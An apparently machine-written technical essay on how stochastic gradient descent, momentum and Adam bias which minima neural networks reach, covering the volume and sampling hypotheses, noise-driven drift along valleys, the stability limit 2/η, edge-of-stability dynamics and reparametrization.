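The sampling version is false as an exact statement in several of the small networks tested. SGD's solutions were more accurate than random ones in some experiments and less accurate in others. The sampling version has better support as a rough statement about orders of magnitude, both from Mingard and colleagues and from the link Zhang and colleagues found between prior probability and accuracy. But both results rely on Gaussian-process estimates for all but the smallest systems. An error of a few orders of magnitude in those estimates would hardly affect the correlation, but it could hide biases as strong as those Peleg and Hein observed.

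The experiments that count solutions avoid these estimates, but they are small. The largest network in Yang and colleagues' study had about a million weights and 250 training examples, and all the counting experiments used training sets that are tiny by current standards. Pakman and colleagues needed up to 645 hours for a single network with 600 images. To save time, they counted only solutions whose test accuracy fell within a window about 10 percentage points wide, which they placed around the peak after trial runs. A second peak outside the window would not appear in their results.

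Binary weights make volume easier to estimate, because it becomes a count of settings, but they remove much of what flatness involves. A weight that can only be +1 or −1 cannot change slightly, so there is no curvature to measure, and it cannot be rescaled. Gradient descent also cannot move directly between such settings. Pakman and colleagues trained their networks with BinaryConnect, which updates continuous weights and converts them to binary ones to compute the outputs. Training therefore searched a different space from the one in which they counted random solutions. The comparison provides evidence about which functions are common in these networks, but little evidence about whether gradient descent in ordinary networks favours large regions.

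The most worrying extrapolation is to wider networks. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network improved SGD but not guess and check. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of random solutions over trained ones faded as width increased. In five of Pakman and colleagues' six comparisons between the basic network and a wider one, SGD's lead over random solutions was larger in the wider network. All three studies suggest that widening a network helps SGD more than it helps random sampling. Modern networks are far wider than any of these, so the training algorithm's bias could matter more in them than in the networks where researchers have been able to count solutions.

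## How the training algorithm's own preferences change the odds

The choice of optimizer affects which solution training finds, so the odds of finding a solution can't be purely proportional to its volume, which depends only on the loss surface and the initialization distribution. For example, suppose a network with two weights, both starting at 0, predicts w₁ + 2w₂ on its only training example, where the right answer is 1. Gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2), in which the loss falls fastest, and stops at (0.2, 0.4). Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a simplified Adam changes both weights at the same speed and stops at (0.33, 0.33). On a new example for which the network predicts w₁ − w₂, gradient descent's solution gives −0.2 and Adam's gives 0.

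### Steep directions shrink first

Scherlis and Belrose consider a cloud of starting points around a minimum. With infinitely small steps, gradient descent shrinks the cloud along each eigenvector by a factor of e^(−λt), where λ is the curvature in that direction and t is the step size times the number of steps. If the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, then at t = 1 the cloud has shrunk to about 0.00005 of its original width in the steep direction and about 0.9 in the flat one.

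A cloud that started round is now 20,000 times as wide in one direction as in the other. The low-loss region is only ten times as wide in one direction as in the other, because its widths are proportional to 1/√λ. Gradient descent therefore does not sample the region evenly. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that the volume hypothesis fails inside a single region and defend it only as a claim about which region gradient descent reaches.

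If the minimum is a single point, the whole cloud of starting points ends up there, so its shape doesn't matter. But if the minima form a connected set, different starting points can end at different positions along it. In the two-weight loss ½(xy − 1)², gradient descent with very small steps keeps x² − y² constant, which determines where on the curve of minima each starting point ends. Suppose both weights start from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Minima with a top eigenvalue above 4 account for 12.6% of the Gaussian volume of a thin strip around the curve, but only 8.5% of starting points flow to them.

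### What noise does near a minimum

SGD with a constant step size never quite settles, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculate how the weights spread out around a minimum. Their method is easiest to follow along one eigenvector with curvature λ. Let c be the variance of a single example's gradient in that direction, so that a batch of B examples has variance c/B. Each step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ and adds noise with variance η²c/B. The variance v of the weights stops changing when

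v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η²c/B,

which gives v = ηc / (Bλ(2 − ηλ)), or about ηc/(2Bλ) if ηλ is small. The result depends on how c varies with the curvature.

| | Same noise in all directions | Noise proportional to the Hessian, c = kλ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the weights | ηc/(2Bλ) | ηk/(2B) |
| Widths for curvatures 10 and 0.1, with η/B = 0.001 and c or k = 1 | 0.007 and 0.07 | 0.022 and 0.022 |
| Average loss above the minimum, for N weights | (ηc/4B) × N | (ηk/4B) × trace |

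With equal noise, the weights follow a density proportional to e^(−L/T), where T = ηc/(2B). If L is the average negative log-probability of n training labels, plus any weight decay, then T = 1/n gives exactly the Bayesian posterior. The Langevin samplers used to estimate the learning coefficient add equal noise for this reason.

When the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, steep directions receive more noise, which offsets their stronger pull back to the minimum. The iterates then spread equally in all directions, whatever the shape of the low-loss region, and their average excess loss is proportional to the trace of the Hessian.

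The noise in real training is closer to the Hessian-shaped case. When a classifier's predicted probabilities are correct, the covariance of its gradients equals the Fisher matrix, which then equals the Hessian. Ahmed and colleagues compared the diagonals of the gradient covariance and the Fisher matrix in two small image classifiers. The cosine between them, which is 1 for a perfect match in shape, averaged between 0.992 and 1.000. The largest entries dominate a cosine, so this result is weak evidence of a match in the many nearly flat directions.

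In both cases the spread depends on the step size and the batch size only through η/B. Smith and Le found support for this when they trained a network with 800 hidden neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and the best batch size grew in proportion to the step size across two orders of magnitude. They proposed that the noise drives SGD towards minima with high Bayesian evidence, though they acknowledged that their argument assumes equal noise and that real noise is not equal.

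These formulas describe the spread around one minimum, not the choice between distant ones. As Mandt and colleagues note, the time noise takes to push the weights over a barrier typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height. The formulas also assume the noise persists, but if a network fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero and SGD stops moving.

### Checking a claimed stationary distribution

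Ahmed and colleagues claim to prove that SGD favours minima with a low trace of F⁻¹H, where F is the Fisher matrix. They assume that the noise has covariance (η/B)F and conclude that the weights settle into a density proportional to e^(−BL/η). In a settled distribution of this kind, the downhill pull must balance the spreading caused by noise. Substituting their density into their own balance condition gives

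∇L = ½F∇L,

which holds near a minimum only if F is twice the identity matrix. That is the equal-noise case. If F equals H instead, the equation of Mandt and colleagues gives a variance of η/(2B) in every direction. For curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and η/B = 0.001, the claimed density has widths of 0.01 and 0.1, while the correct widths are both 0.022.

The next step of the proof has a separate problem. Integrating the claimed density around a minimum gives a mass proportional to 1/√det H, the ordinary volume formula. Ahmed and colleagues multiply and divide this by √det F, then drop the divisor as if it were constant. They acknowledge that the rewriting is an algebraic identity and that the mass depends only on H. Dropping the divisor is valid only if det F is the same at the minima being compared, and in that case F cannot affect their ranking.

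The theorem also assumes zero training loss at every minimum, but then there is no noise at the minimum, so the assumed covariance cannot hold there. Their measurements of the noise may still be useful, but they suggest a round cloud and an excess loss proportional to the ordinary trace.

### Drift along connected minima

Noise can also move the weights along a valley of equally good minima. Let z be the position along the valley floor, s the distance from the floor, and λ(z) the curvature across the valley, so that the loss is ½λ(z)s². The slope of the loss along the valley is then ½λ′(z)s². This is zero on the floor, but off the floor the loss falls towards the part of the valley with lower curvature. If the noise keeps s² at an average of v, the average slope is ½λ′(z)v.

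With equal noise, v is T/λ, so the average slope equals the slope of ½T ln λ. For several steep directions, these terms add up to ½T times the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant in those directions. The weights therefore spend time in each part of the valley in proportion to its cross-section, as they would under sampling by volume. With Hessian-shaped noise, v is the same everywhere, so the average slope equals the slope of a constant times the Hessian's trace, and the weights drift towards the lowest trace.

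The two kinds of noise can push the weights in opposite directions. Suppose the two curvatures across a valley are 1 and 1 at its left end and 3 and 0.01 at its right end. The trace is 2 on the left and 3.01 on the right, so Hessian-shaped noise pushes the weights left. But the valley's cross-section is nearly six times as large on the right, so noise that is equal in all directions pushes them right.

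In the two-weight example, if the correct answer at each step is randomly 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the gradient noise at a minimum is ±0.5·(y, x), and its covariance is exactly 0.25 times the Hessian. Each gradient step multiplies x² − y² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error on that step. If the answer is fixed, r goes to zero and x² − y² stops changing. Random answers keep r² at about 0.28 on average near the minimum (1.34, 0.74), so at η = 0.1, x² − y² halves roughly every 250 steps and the weights drift towards (1, 1), the flattest minimum on the curve.

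Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that SGD drifts towards flatter minima when the minima form a smooth surface and the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to it, according to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026). Their result describes the limit of small step sizes η, where the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or roughly a million at a step size of 0.001.

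Larsson extends the analysis to minima that do not form a smooth surface, using equal noise. For the loss x⁴y², the minima are the two axes. The learning coefficient is ½ along the x-axis, because the loss rises like y² there, and ¼ along the y-axis, where it rises like x⁴. Larsson's calculation suggests that weights on the x-axis are pulled towards the crossing with strength 2/|x|, and that once they reach the crossing they stay on the y-axis. In general, the drift leads to minima with lower learning coefficients, which Bayesian learning also favours.

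This gives a possible reason why a local search would find the same solutions as a Bayesian one, but Larsson derives the likely limiting motion without proving that the noisy process converges to it. The method also does not cover Hessian-shaped noise or non-analytic activation functions such as ReLU.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker defend a closer link to Bayesian learning. They expect SGD to settle into a modified posterior that gives extra weight to places training can easily reach. In their experiments, the distance the weights travelled late in training grew more slowly than in ordinary random motion, which they model as diffusion through a porous material. However, they assume large batches and approximate the noise late in training by a single number at each point. This is close to assuming equal noise, which by itself leads to a Bayesian form near a minimum. The slow movement also makes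 it less certain that a training run lasts long enough to reach the modified posterior.

### The stability limit

The exact formula for the variance has 2 − ηλ in its denominator, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature, so the variance grows without limit as λ approaches 2/η. When λ exceeds 2/η, gradient descent cannot settle in the minimum even without noise.

At a step size of 0.1, the limit on the top eigenvalue is 20. In the two-weight example, the top eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the weights can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), although both points compute the same function. A run that starts at (10, 0.1001), where the loss is half a millionth, multiplies its error by about −9 at each step. After six steps the loss is above 600,000.

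When the curvature is only slightly too high, gradient descent can move to a flatter minimum instead of diverging. In a run that starts at (5, 0.202), near a minimum with a top eigenvalue of 25, the loss rises from 0.00005 to about 8 over 16 steps. The weights then settle near (3.6, 0.28), where the top eigenvalue is about 13.

The limit cuts the infinitely long valley to a finite length. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where x is between 0.22 and 4.47, or at the mirror-image minima with both signs reversed. Volume does not reflect this restriction. The two minima compared earlier, one with eigenvalues of 1 and 1 and the other with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, have low-loss regions of equal area, but at this step size training can stay only at the first.

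The limit also depends on the algorithm. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. Cohen and colleagues derive a limit of (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak momentum and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov momentum. With β = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, these limits are 38 and 13.6. The minimum at (5, 0.2) is therefore stable under Polyak momentum but unstable under Nesterov momentum and ordinary gradient descent.

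### Training at the edge

On a parabola, gradient descent diverges when the curvature exceeds the limit. Cohen and colleagues found that real networks behave this way only at first. In one small network trained with a step size of 0.01, the oscillation along the steepest direction grew after the top eigenvalue crossed 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Then the loss resumed its uneven decline while the top eigenvalue hovered near the limit, a regime they call the edge of stability.

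Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training does not diverge. The cause is the same slope of ½λ′s² that produces drift along a valley, except that s now comes from the oscillation rather than from noise. The process repeats in a cycle:

1. Ordinary descent raises the top eigenvalue.
2. Once it passes 2/η, the oscillation across the valley grows.
3. A large oscillation pushes the weights towards lower curvature.
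4. The top eigenvalue falls below 2/η, and the oscillation dies down.

Averaged over these cycles, gradient descent follows nearly the same path as a method that lowers the loss while keeping the top eigenvalue at or below 2/η.

With small batches, noise adds to the oscillation, so the push towards lower curvature begins before the eigenvalue reaches the limit. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculate that the top eigenvalue should settle near

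2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

In this formula, α measures how fast descent raises the eigenvalue, β how strongly the oscillation lowers it, and σ² is the variance of the batch noise along the steepest direction. Halving the batch size doubles σ², which also doubles the gap below 2/η if α and β stay the same. The formula agreed with measurements on three kinds of image classifiers, although the theory assumes that only one direction is near the limit at a time. Liao and colleagues also confirm a 2025 proposal by Andreyev and Beneventano that the quantity that settles at 2/η in SGD is the average curvature of each batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient.

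Gan (2026) proves in *Product-Stability* where gradient descent ends for many losses that depend on the product xy. If it starts near a minimum slightly too sharp for the step size η, it leaves, moves along the valley and settles where the sharpness is just below 2/η. For the loss ln cosh(xy − 1), which resembles a parabola near the minimum and a straight line further away, Gan's formula gives a final top eigenvalue of about 19.85 at a step size of 0.1. The theorem does not cover the squared loss, because its third and fourth derivatives are zero, but earlier proofs do. In the numerical example above, gradient descent on the squared loss ended with sharpness much further below 2/η.

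*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the top eigenvalue rises during training only if it starts below the level where it would stabilize. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold from a function of two consecutive points on the training path. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives a continuous-time model that reproduces the loss spikes and the eigenvalue's oscillation. *The Road Taken* (2026) compares several optimizers on the same network and finds that they deviate systematically from the limits calculated for parabolas, so those limits are approximate even without batch noise.

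### Adam's different geometry

Adam has a stability limit too, but it applies to a rescaled curvature. Cohen et al. (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, find that when Adam uses all the data at every step, the top eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian typically settles at 38/η with the common momentum setting of 0.9. Preconditioning divides the curvatures by the recent gradient sizes that Adam uses to scale its steps. Adam scales down the steps for weights with large gradients, so it can stay at minima whose ordinary curvature would make gradient descent diverge.

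In the two-weight example, the gradients of x and y are proportional to y and x, respectively. Dividing the curvatures y² and x² by the sizes of these gradients gives a preconditioned curvature proportional to |x| + |y|. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies this curvature by about 5 and the ordinary top eigenvalue by 50. Rescaling therefore still affects Adam, but less than it affects gradient descent.

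Adam also follows a different path from gradient descent. The simplified version of Adam that moves all weights at the same speed keeps x − y constant here, while gradient descent with very small steps keeps x² − y² constant. Starting from (1.5, 1), simplified Adam ends at (1.28, 0.78) and gradient descent ends at (1.34, 0.74).

Adam also changes the drift calculation. Suppose each weight has its own curvature λ, the noise is Hessian-shaped, and Adam divides each step by the typical size of that noise, which is proportional to √λ. The variance of each weight is then proportional to 1/√λ, and the average slope along the valley pushes the weights toward a smaller sum of √λ. In the valley whose curvatures are 1 and 1 at the left end and 3 and 0.01 at the right end, this sum is 2 on the left and 1.83 on the right. Adam would therefore drift right, the direction that sampling by volume favors,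 while SGD would drift left. This calculation leaves out momentum and interactions between weights, so it shows only that conclusions about SGD's drift need not hold for Adam.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that such differences could explain why adaptive methods like Adam often generalize worse than SGD. They view these methods as approximations of natural gradient descent, which takes steps of a given size in the network's outputs instead of its weights. Adaptive methods could partly undo the way the architecture maps weights to functions, and so lose some of the advantage that simple functions gain from filling more of weight space. They did not test this idea.

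### Whether a forecast must survive rescaling

These results support the earlier point that a prediction about training, unlike a claim about a function, may depend on how the weights are scaled. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can stay at only one of the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and a measure that gives both the same value cannot predict this.

The same is true of a change of coordinates. In the one-weight example with valleys A and B, the second derivatives at the bottoms are 20 and 0.2 with respect to w, but 320 and 1,044 with respect to u = 1/w. Gradient descent on w with a step size of 0.2 can settle only where the second derivative is below 10, so it can settle in B but not in A. Gradient descent on u with a step size of 0.005 has a limit of 400, so it can settle in A but not in B. Sharpness in the training coordinates predicts both outcomes, which no measure that ignores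 the coordinates could do.

However, people usually want to know which function training will return, not which copy of it. That forecast has to add up the chances of all the weights that compute the function. Scherlis and Belrose write the chance that training ends in any set of weights as a product:

chance of ending in the set = prior probability of the set × average density ratio.

The density ratio at a point is the density of trained networks there divided by the density of initial networks, and the average is weighted by the initialization distribution. If the set contains every copy of a function, the product is the same whichever copy a researcher measures. The product still depends on the initialization and the optimizer, as it should. Sharpness at a single copy determines neither factor.

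In the two-weight example, the stability limit determines whether training can end at (10, 0.1), but it barely affects how often training finds the function once all the copies are added up. At a step size of 0.1, the limit rules out an infinitely long part of the valley. However, if both weights start from a standard normal distribution, gradient descent with very small steps would end in that part in only about one run in 90,000.

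The limit rules out a whole function only if even its flattest copy is too sharp. If the correct output in the two-weight example were 15 instead of 1, the top eigenvalue would be at least 30 at every minimum, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 could not settle at any of them. Marion and Chizat observed this kind of cutoff in deep networks without activation functions. Training failed above a critical step size of about 2 divided by the lowest possible top eigenvalue, and the cutoff did not depend on the scale of the initial weights. Rescaling does not change the sharpness of the flattest copy, so an invariant measure is the right one for predicting this cutoff.

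This cutoff does not always apply to classifiers. With cross-entropy loss on data that the network can separate perfectly, the curvature approaches zero as the weights grow, and for simple linear classifiers gradient descent converges at any step size. So for most functions, a forecast requires the density ratio as well as the stability limit. Scherlis and Belrose propose that differences in prior probability should outweigh differences in this ratio even at the end of training. They suggest testing this by measuring how much of the initialization distribution around a starting point leads to the same trained behaviour.
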